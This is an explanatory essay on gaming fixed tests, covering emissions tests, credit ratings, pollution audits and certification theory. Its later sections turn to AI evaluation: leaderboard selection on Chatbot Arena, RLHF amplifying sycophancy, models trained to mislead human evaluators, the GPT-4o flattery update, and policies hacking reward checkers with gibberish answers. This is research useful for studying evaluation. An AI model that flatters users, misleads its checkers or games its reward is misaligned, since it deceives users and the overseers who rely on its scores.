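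High emissions on the road don't prove that a car has illegal software. In July 2026, after a trial that examined 20 sample cars, the High Court in London rejected most of the main allegations against Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, though the judge found some faults. Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reports that the court refused the claimants permission to appeal in October. Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) says their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly.

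Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025), in *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, cite an analysis of 1,400 official tests on older diesel models that found "extreme" NOx emissions in 40% to 75% of cases. They take this as a sign that prohibited devices were almost certainly in use.

### Taking the test onto the road

Since September 2017, new models in the EU must also pass a test on real roads, with portable instruments that measure NOx and particles. The route, traffic and weather vary within set bounds, so engineers can no longer tune a car to one series of speeds. To allow for measurement error, the EU first set the NOx limit on the road at 2.1 times the laboratory limit, then cut it to 1.43 times and later to 1.1 times.

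The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes its road tests of 117 cars in *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). All roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limits for NOx. Most of the older diesels emitted far more than their laboratory limits of 0.18 or 0.08 grams per kilometer, in some cases several grams.

Independent measurements mostly agree that the change was large. Ježek Brecelj and colleagues followed cars around Slovenia in a vehicle fitted with instruments, and found that diesels approved under the road rules emitted 86% less NOx than those approved shortly before. TU Dresden (2025), whose researchers study roadside measurements from across Europe, points out that NOx from new diesels had for a long time increased while the legal limits tightened. In the newest cars, it sometimes approaches zero, according to Yang, Rushton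 and Tate (2025), in *Detected or not?*

The main exception is a 2021 roadside study in Edinburgh and Glasgow. GreenFleet's *Majority of post-RDE Euro 6 cars still over-emitting, tests show* reports that most diesels built after the road test was introduced still emitted too much, despite significant improvements. Different test conditions may explain part of the disagreement. The Scottish study measured whatever vehicles drove past, while the Joint Research Centre drove its cars within the conditions the rules cover and used the more generous road limits.

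The EU still measures carbon dioxide on a fixed laboratory cycle, whereas carmakers had to control NOx under varied conditions. In broadly the same years, excess NOx from new diesels mostly disappeared, while the carbon dioxide gap shrank and then began to grow again. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the test, because the EU also strengthened checks on cars already in use, and carmakers could cut NOx by fitting better exhaust treatment, while burning less fuel is probably harder.

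### Credit ratings and score cutoffs

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and divided each one into slices. Investors in the safest slice got paid first, and a bank wanted a rating agency to give the top grade, AAA, to as large a slice as possible. The agencies made their rating models available to the banks, so a bank could try different mixtures of loans on its own computers, without paying for each attempt, until the model allowed a large AAA slice.

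An experienced analyst might be able to correct a model that is easy to game. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, tested this with 916 CDOs. They compared the AAA slice implied by a leading agency's main model with the slice the agency approved. The agency often approved a larger slice than the model implied, and it made the largest adjustments where the model was strictest. CDOs with larger adjustments later had more severe downgrades.

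Human judgment therefore made these ratings worse. But the bank that sold a CDO also paid for its rating, so analysts had a reason to be generous. The study doesn't show how well they would have corrected the model if investors had paid them. The agency also broke its own rules, since before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA, the next grade down.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) show in *The failure of models that predict failure* how a fixed model can become less accurate even if nobody falsifies its inputs. They studied US subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when lenders were selling a growing share of their loans to investors who saw only some facts about each borrower, such as the credit score. As sales grew, lenders increasingly based interest rates on those facts and neglected other information they could have collected.

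Suppose half the borrowers with a certain score have secure jobs and a 10% chance of default, while the other half have insecure jobs and a 30% chance. If lenders turn away the second group, a model fitted to the loans will predict a 10% default rate for that score. If lenders then stop asking about jobs, the true rate rises to 20%, but the model still predicts 10%. Rajan and colleagues found that a model fitted to the early loans underpredicted later defaults in this way, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

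A hard cutoff can also lead lenders to check borrowers less carefully once they pass it. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) compared subprime loans on either side of a credit score of 620, which lenders treated as a rule of thumb. Among loans with little documentation, those just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than those just below it, though they should have been slightly safer. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders screened borrowers less carefully when they could easily sell the loan.

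Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, argue instead that lenders took the cutoff from the underwriting guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies, and would have used it even for loans they kept. If so, the jump in defaults doesn't show that selling loans made lenders less careful. Under either explanation, a borrower with a credit score of 621 got less scrutiny than one with 619.

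### Clustering just past the line

When a small improvement earns a large reward, companies tend to stop just past the point where they qualify. US buyers of inefficient cars pay a "gas guzzler" tax of $1,000 for a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing for one rated at 22.5. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjust fuel economy ratings precisely enough to land on the favorable side of such cutoffs. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, found that products similarly cluster at the minimum efficiency for the US Energy Star label.

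Sometimes companies change a different feature. Japan set fuel economy targets that became easier in steps as a car's weight increased. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimate that carmakers responded by making about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. These cars met the rule without cheating, but the extra weight did nothing to improve fuel economy.

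A cluster alone doesn't show whether anyone has cheated. A car that moves from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon may really use slightly less fuel. To tell a small improvement from a false reading, somebody has to measure the product again.

### Auditors and inspectors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) checked pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, but they could choose the auditor and negotiate the fee. The audit reports showed a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, so the researchers sent other teams to repeat the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the other teams found that 59% did.

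The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

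Both groups of plants faced the same limit. The false readings came from people whom the plants could reward or replace, and getting honest readings required independent pay and repeat measurements. A fixed standard is therefore only as reliable as the person who applies it, unless the operator both automates the measurement and secures the equipment.

The same team tested human discretion more directly in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). Gujarat's environmental regulator normally let its staff decide which plants to inspect. In the experiment, the regulator roughly doubled inspections at some plants but had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, because inspectors already had a good idea of where to look. The researchers fitted a model to these results and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator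 cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

The inspectors were in a different position from the rating analysts Griffin and Tang studied, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The inspectors worked for the regulator and had information that a random draw ignored, while the analysts had an incentive to find reasons for a better grade. The inspectors also chose which plants to check, not what verdict to give, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would have graded plants better than a fixed limit did.

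### Designing a rating that companies can falsify

*Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2023) studies how a certifier should rate companies that respond to the rating. In the model, a company chooses how much effort to put into quality. The certifier announces its rating system in advance, observes a measure of quality, and tells buyers something about it. Buyers then pay what they expect the product to be worth. The certifier wants to maximize its income from fees.

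If companies can't manipulate the measure, the best rating is deterministic, though it may still hide information. In one example with two kinds of company, quality runs from 0 to 1. The certifier earns 0.250 on average if it publishes exact scores, and 0.259 if it gives all products above 0.353 the same grade. The shared grade raises what the weaker kind of company can earn, so the certifier can charge a higher fee without losing those companies as customers.

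If companies can manipulate the measure, the best rating has to include some randomness. This follows from Saeedi and Shourideh's assumption that the cost of faking grows with the square of the number of points faked. If faking *d* points costs *d*² dollars and the price jumps by $100 at the boundary between two grades, every company less than 10 points below the boundary will gain by faking its way over. The best system therefore can't have any jumps in price.

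Publishing exact scores removes the jumps but still rewards faking. If each point adds $1 to the price, a company will fake half a point, because any further faking costs more than it earns. If the certifier instead publishes the score only half the time, at random, and nothing otherwise, an extra point is worth 50 cents on average and the company fakes only a quarter of a point. But honest improvements also earn half as much.

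The best system balances these effects. Under some further assumptions, it reveals middling scores exactly and randomizes at the extremes. As faking becomes easier, it reveals more scores exactly and randomizes fewer, because the certifier needs larger price differences to encourage any honest effort, and randomness makes those differences smaller.

*Test Design Under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a simpler decision, whether to approve or reject an agent who can secretly falsify, at a cost, what the test measures. Saeedi and Shourideh point out that the aim there is an accurate decision rather than more effort. The best test has a passing bar above the real standard, set on the expectation that qualified agents will falsify to reach it. It also approves unqualified agents some of the time, so that they have no reason to falsify.

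In Braverman and Garg's 100-point example, there is one person at each score, the real standard is 50, and each faked point uses up 0.01 of the value of a pass. Suppose the designer always accepts a score of 100, never accepts 50 to 99, and accepts lower scores with a chance equal to the score, such as 30% for a 30. Someone at 30 would give up 0.7 to reach 100, for a net gain of 0.3, the same as they would expect without faking. Someone at 50 has no chance without faking, so they give up 0.5 for a certain pass.

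| Rule | Wrong decisions | Costs paid by qualified people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| Accept with a chance equal to the score | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Always accept 100, never 50 to 99, lower scores by chance | 12.25 | 12.75 | 25 |

The last rule makes half as many mistakes as the simple random one, but it puts a burden of faking on qualified people that is as large as the improvement. A designer who cares only about accuracy would prefer the last rule, while one who gives that burden equal weight would be indifferent between the two. Neither random rule would work if retries were free, and the same is true of Braverman and Garg's other rules.

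### Noise as a defense against bribery

In these models the certifier is honest. *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) considers one that might take bribes for false certificates. Buyers discover a product's true quality by using it, and they stop trusting the certifier if the certificate was wrong. The certifier therefore has to weigh a bribe today against its future fees.

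Suppose buyers pay 100 for a high-quality product and nothing for a low-quality one, and half of all products are high quality. If certificates reveal quality exactly, a producer with a low-quality product would pay a bribe of up to 100 for the top certificate. But suppose the certifier announces that it will give the top certificate to a random half of high-quality products and a lower certificate to all other products. A third of the products with the lower certificate are now high quality, so buyers pay 33 for them. The top certificate adds only 67 to the price, so a producer with a low-quality product would pay a bribe of at most 67 for it.

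The randomness also creates a new temptation, because a producer with a good product expects 67 on average from the lottery and would pay up to 33 extra for a guaranteed top certificate. Pollrich and Wagner find that the noisy system can still keep a certifier honest when exact disclosure would not. A certifier who cares enough about future profits can stay honest while revealing everything, but a somewhat less patient one needs the noise.

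This works only if the certifier runs its lottery honestly and buyers can recognize a false certificate. Buyers can do so in the example because an honest lottery never gives a bad product the top certificate. If it sometimes did, a corrupt certifier could give a bad product the top certificate and blame chance.

### Separating the fixed rule from the stakes

The car tests, rating models and cutoffs were fixed, but companies also knew the rules, had a lot of money at stake and needed to satisfy only a narrow measure. Any of these could explain the gaming.

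The Dutch fuel data help separate the effect of high stakes from the effect of a fixed, public test. European regulators had used the same driving cycle for consumer labels and pollution limits for about a decade before they tied carbon rules to it. The test was already fixed and public in those years, yet the gap between rated and on-road fuel consumption stayed between 12% and 20%. The gap rose sharply only after 2007, when the EU announced its carbon standard and governments began to base car taxes on the same ratings. All carmakers faced the new rules at about the same time, so Reynaert and Sallee had no unregulated group to compare them with. But the timing suggests that a fixed, public test can go for years without much gaming if little depends on the results.

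A noisier laboratory would not have helped much either. Suppose each car's carbon reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. Taping over the seams would still have lowered the average reading. For a carmaker with 20 equally popular models, most of the error would have cancelled out, leaving about 1% in the average that the regulator uses. The noise could have made tricks harder to discover, since it would take about 400 tests with the tape and 400 without for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% saving. But a carmaker can run those comparisons in its own, more precise laboratory.

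The speeds that the driver follows in the test would not have stayed secret for long either, because a carmaker that pays for the test facility and supplies the car can soon find them out. In the mortgage market, adding random error to a model that uses only a few facts would not have given lenders a reason to collect the facts it left out.

The Gujarat audits are the best evidence that a fixed standard can work even when the stakes are high. The limits were public and the same for all the plants in the experiment, but false reports of compliance fell by 80% in the group where researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. The researchers made these changes all at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

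## Human raters as judges of AI models

People who rate AI models usually read two responses and choose the one they like better. They often disagree, so human feedback looks like a clear case of a noisy evaluator. Developers use it for public leaderboards, which rank models by votes, and for RLHF, which turns people's choices into a training reward. In both, models seem to have gained more from tastes and blind spots that many raters share than from the noise.

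### How often raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human ratings that developers use to train language models. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, not counting pairs on which every rater was close to indifferent. Disagreement can be even higher when the question is personal. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, two raters chose the same response 57.6% of the time on average, compared with about 50% expected by chance. But the nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two raters.

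Many of these disagreements aren't mistakes. Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes in a sample and found that differences over length contributed to 38% of disagreements in one collection and 44% in the other. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%.

A rater's preference for short answers, like an examiner's severity, acts as noise if the model gets its raters at random. But a chatbot with access to a user's earlier conversations can learn that user's preferences and cater to them.

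### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site converts the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that engineers use to fit reward models. A model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57% of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only one score. To find the hidden versions, they used a script to collect about 5,900 contests and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic labs. Several of the researchers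 worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

The researchers then simulated how much a company gains by choosing its highest-scoring version. A summary in the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions, but the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. The first figure requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only about 27. LMArena, which runs the site, objected that the researchers had chosen the standard deviation arbitrarily. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes lucky scores with real differences between versions.

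An appendix to the paper makes it possible to separate them. If a model faces equally strong opponents, the random error in its score has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The table gives the average gain from publishing the best of 50 versions, calculated with this formula.

| Versions | Votes for each | Average gain | Part due to luck | Part due to real differences |
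|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 3,000 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Identical | 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| True scores vary by 20 points (standard deviation) | 3,000 | 47 | 4 | 43 |
| True scores vary by 20 points (standard deviation) | 1,000 | 51 | 12 | 39 |

Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for the first row, but their approximation overstates the gain. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives about 11. The two sides therefore nearly agree about how much a company can gain by luck. They disagree mainly about whether a company does anything wrong by finding a version that voters really prefer.

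Singh and colleagues also ran a live test, entering two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the site. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance is a less likely explanation for that gap, but one pair isn't enough to tell how much versions usually differ.

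LMArena replied that it publishes results only for models that the public can use. That rule doesn't prevent selection, since a company can use the private scores to decide which version to release. LMArena also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the model's score would be labeled provisional until it had received 2,000 fresh votes.

The site has since gone further in some ways. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it would share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a "preliminary" label for any model that a company tested anonymously before release, which stays until enough new votes arrive. But companies can still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and allowing perhaps three versions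 at a time.

Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck because a lucky score is unlikely to repeat. If the site adds 2,000 fresh votes to the original 3,000, the 14 points in the first row shrink to about nine. Counting only the fresh votes would remove all 14. The 43 points in the third row would remain, because voters really prefer that version.

### Tuning a model to voters' tastes

A model version that wins more votes may not be more accurate or more useful. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version gave longer, more engaging answers than the one Meta released to the public, and used many emojis, which the public version did not. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a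 customized model to optimize for human preference".

Yet LMArena doesn't object to such tuning in general. According to The Decoder, it told critics that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if the score is meant to measure what visitors like. But a company that picks a model for legal research because of its rank probably wants to know something other than what visitors like, and for that purpose a gain from emojis is targeted gaming.

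Companies can also learn what visitors ask. In the data that Singh and colleagues examined, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month. The researchers trained a model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples coming from the site. On 500 difficult prompts from the site, its win rate against a rival rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On a test of general knowledge, its score fell from 66.5% with none of the site's examples to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. LMArena points out that a language model judged the answers to the 500 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how many human votes the training would have won. It does suggest that the public's questions are predictable enough to train for.

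### Turning many raters into one fixed grader

In RLHF, the policy usually trains against a reward model fitted to people's choices, rather than against the people themselves. Suppose raters see two equally good responses, one of which agrees with the user, and choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. A single choice is almost no evidence of this preference, but over 10,000 choices the random error in the percentage falls to about half a percentage point, so the preference is clear. The fitted reward model then scores the agreeable response higher every time, by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

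Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what happens next. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. In the ideal version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each response y from π₀(y) to

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(βr(y))

where r(y) is the reward and β measures how strongly training favors it over staying close to the original model. If half of the original responses are agreeable and β is 10, the bonus of 0.2 raises the share to 88%. Generating ten responses and keeping the one with the highest reward would raise it to 99.9%, if they were equally good otherwise. A preference that barely influences a single rater can therefore decide nearly every response. Training directly on individual votes would push the model the same way, because the average vote contains the same preference.

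A majority preference for agreement doesn't always have this effect. Suppose raters compare ten agreeable responses with one that corrects the user. They choose each of the first nine over the correction 55% of the time, but choose the tenth, which is absurd, only 10% of the time. In log-odds, the nine small bonuses add up to 1.8, and the one penalty is 2.2. The reward model therefore scores the correction higher than the average agreeable response, and gentle training makes the policy less sycophantic.

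Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's wrong answer above a correction. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring response from larger sets made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. These reward models, trained on human feedback, therefore scored corrections higher on most questions, but a policy can still increase its reward through sycophancy on a large minority.

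A reward model can also make errors that its raters don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to create pairs in which one response exaggerated a single feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Models that score or compare responses disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

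The training data probably explain this. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because experts use more jargon and also write better answers. A reward model that learns to reward the jargon itself will overrate a bad answer full of technical terms, even though people don't. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the disagreement to 32.5% by adding training examples in which the exaggerated response loses.

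Reward models' scores also don't show how divided the raters were. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one response about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed. If 60% of people want detailed answers and 40% want brief ones, a policy trained on such a reward may give everyone detailed answers, because the reward model removes the minority's preference along with the noise in the ratings.

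### Convincing people who are trying to check

Raters' shared habits matter more when errors are hard to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that are very weak by today's standards. One model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

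For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training.

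| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar judgments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Model training made the outputs hardly any more correct, yet most evaluators made more errors afterward. The share who did was between 71% and 90%, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people didn't cause the change. Noise in the verdicts can't explain it either, because careless mistakes should have been about as common before training as after it. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before.

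When answering questions, the trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test an evaluator wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. Evaluators' verdicts on programs were only moderately correlated, at 0.63, but their tests were similar enough for the same trick to work on many evaluators.

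As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the output was correct. Those models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, taught the other models to mislead people. The result for programs calls for cautious interpretation because the reward there was a crude automatic check. It shows that a policy can learn to fool people by training against a fixed imitation of them.

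### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

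OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because the company changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop a model that had learned to please people. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company trusted the users and released it. The trial would have exposed a model that had merely been lucky in training, but it couldn't expose this one because the users in the trial also enjoyed being pleased. OpenAI has since promised to block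 releases over behavior problems even when such trials go well.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users may be an especially risky reward. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that feedback rewards sycophancy most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. If they are right, having an independent rater judge each conversation would help, even if that rater were as noisy as the user.

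### What fresh human ratings can correct

RLHF usually trains a fixed reward model on noisy human ratings, so it is misleading to contrast noisy humans with fixed machines. It is more useful to distinguish errors that a new group of raters would catch from errors they would repeat. New raters can correct a leaderboard score that was high by chance, or notice that a reward model overrates jargon. They are much less likely to catch flattery they enjoy or a flaw they don't have time to find.

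People have an advantage over a reward model because they can notice something new and change their minds, not because their judgments are random. OpenAI changed its mind within days of releasing its update, whereas a fixed reward model would have kept giving the same answers high scores. To use that advantage, a developer has to give some raters more time or better information than the people whose choices trained the model, and then act on what those raters find.

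## Fixed graders in reinforcement learning: which errors get exploited

Gupta and Joshi write that the report on DeepSeek-R1, the model that popularized RLVR, favored rule-based rewards because they resist hacking. They add that a paper on the PRIME training method calls exact match with an answer key unhackable. Simple checks on short answers do resist hacking well because they almost never accept a wrong answer, but a fully deterministic grader isn't guaranteed to be that reliable at rejecting wrong answers.

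### What protects a rule-based checker

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on mathematical answers from a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But they rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of an unexpected format, and 22% on the hardest set of problems. A policy trained against such a checker gets no reward for some correct answers, but there are almost no wrong answers that the checker would reward.

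These figures describe ordinary answers, not answers chosen to fool the checker. For example, the program that accepts off-by-one answers above 10,000 would look just as accurate on a test with few large numbers.

Huang and colleagues then added a small language-model judge to recheck answers the rules rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model's best average score across six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0 when trained with the rules alone and 57.3 when trained with the judge as well. They then fine-tuned the judge on labeled examples, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 iterations of training with the fine-tuned judge, the policy was answering with a single character such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish, and the judge was accepting these answers. The training reward surged, while the true reward, as estimated by GPT-4o, later fell steeply.

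The original judge had nearly the same weakness. When the researchers tested it directly on such symbols, it accepted 24% of them, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned judge. Yet the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy may have been too weak to find out how. Another judge, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, accepted only 0.2%, and the policy trained against it didn't learn to hack it.

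### How much of the signal survives random errors

Suppose a pass-or-fail grader accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b, whatever else the answers contain. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

If the grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect grader.

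Random errors weaken the training signal but don't give the policy anything to exploit. No phrase or format raises a wrong answer's chance of passing above 20%, so the policy can increase its average reward only by being right more often. Submitting wrong answers repeatedly in the hope that one passes doesn't help either, because training counts every grade, not just the best one.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect of J on the common training method that divides each reward by the group's standard deviation. On average, a correct answer's adjusted reward exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Noise slows learning more on hard questions. With 20% errors in each direction, this lead falls by 40%, from 2 to 1.2, on a question the model gets right half the time, and by 59%, from 3.3 to 1.4, on a question it gets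 right 10% of the time.

In this theory, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipping the test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems. The table shows the averages after training, over five runs per setting.

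| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning. But the runs lasted only two passes through the training data, too few to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. The prediction also assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, which many developers use, the theory predicts that noise lowers the final accuracy as well.

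At the same J, false positives did more damage than false negatives. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the formula gives a correct program a lead of about 1.6 with the false negatives but only 0.7 with the false positives, because the wrong programs that get rewarded outnumber the correct ones. False negatives reduce the lead more once the model solves a problem more than half the time.

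### How much noise models tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and reversed every test result in a random share of the groups of responses. When they reversed up to 20% of groups, the model's score late in training was within one point of the noise-free score. It was two points below the noise-free score at 30% and dropped sharply at 40%. The estimates are imprecise enough that the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

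Reversing every grade in a group flips the sign of each response's advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, they cancel the signal from another 20% on average, leaving 60% of the original signal, which equals J. Noise that affects responses separately can also mix up their ranking within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the grades of 10% of individual responses, the model's best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed 10% of groups and 90.0% without noise.

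Gupta and Joshi cite a result from Lv and colleagues (2025) in which training tolerated even more noise. With the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, making J 0.2, a Qwen model's score on the benchmark MATH-500 rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without noise. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

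Other studies also find that tolerance for bad rewards depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost the whole key was wrong, whereas Llama models earned high rewards but did poorly on new problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) concludes that a model tolerates bad rewards when its existing abilities suit the task.

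A model can't learn much mathematics from an almost entirely wrong answer key, so some of the improvement must come from abilities it already had. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised a mathematical Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for a Llama model. A high score after noisy training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the noisy signal.

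### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that randomly flipped verdicts are a poor model of grading errors in practice, because RLVR typically uses deterministic checkers. If the answer key is wrong, the checker rewards the same wrong answer every time.

Earlier researchers had trained models on an answer key made up of a Qwen model's answers, all of which they believed were wrong. Zhu and Kang found that 16% of those answers were correct, removed them, and trained the same Qwen model on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with a correct key, about the same score as when they rewarded any answer in the required format. When only 10% of the key was wrong, accuracy still fell by 1.5 points on average.

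Zhu and Kang also checked 600 problems from a popular collection in which models turn questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Models trained on the uncorrected problems were about 6% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

A wrong key is a systematic error, so these results don't contradict the ones for random flips. Gupta and Joshi classify it as an error the policy can't exploit. But Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward from the wrong key than from the correct one, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. The model learned no general trick from these undeserved rewards that it could use on other problems, which may be why accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing.

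### Planting errors in a correct checker

Egashira and colleagues planted known errors in a correct checker to see which ones models would exploit. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on simple arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Before training, the models solved about a fifth of the problems. The table shows how many new problems each model solved on the first attempt after training.

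| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
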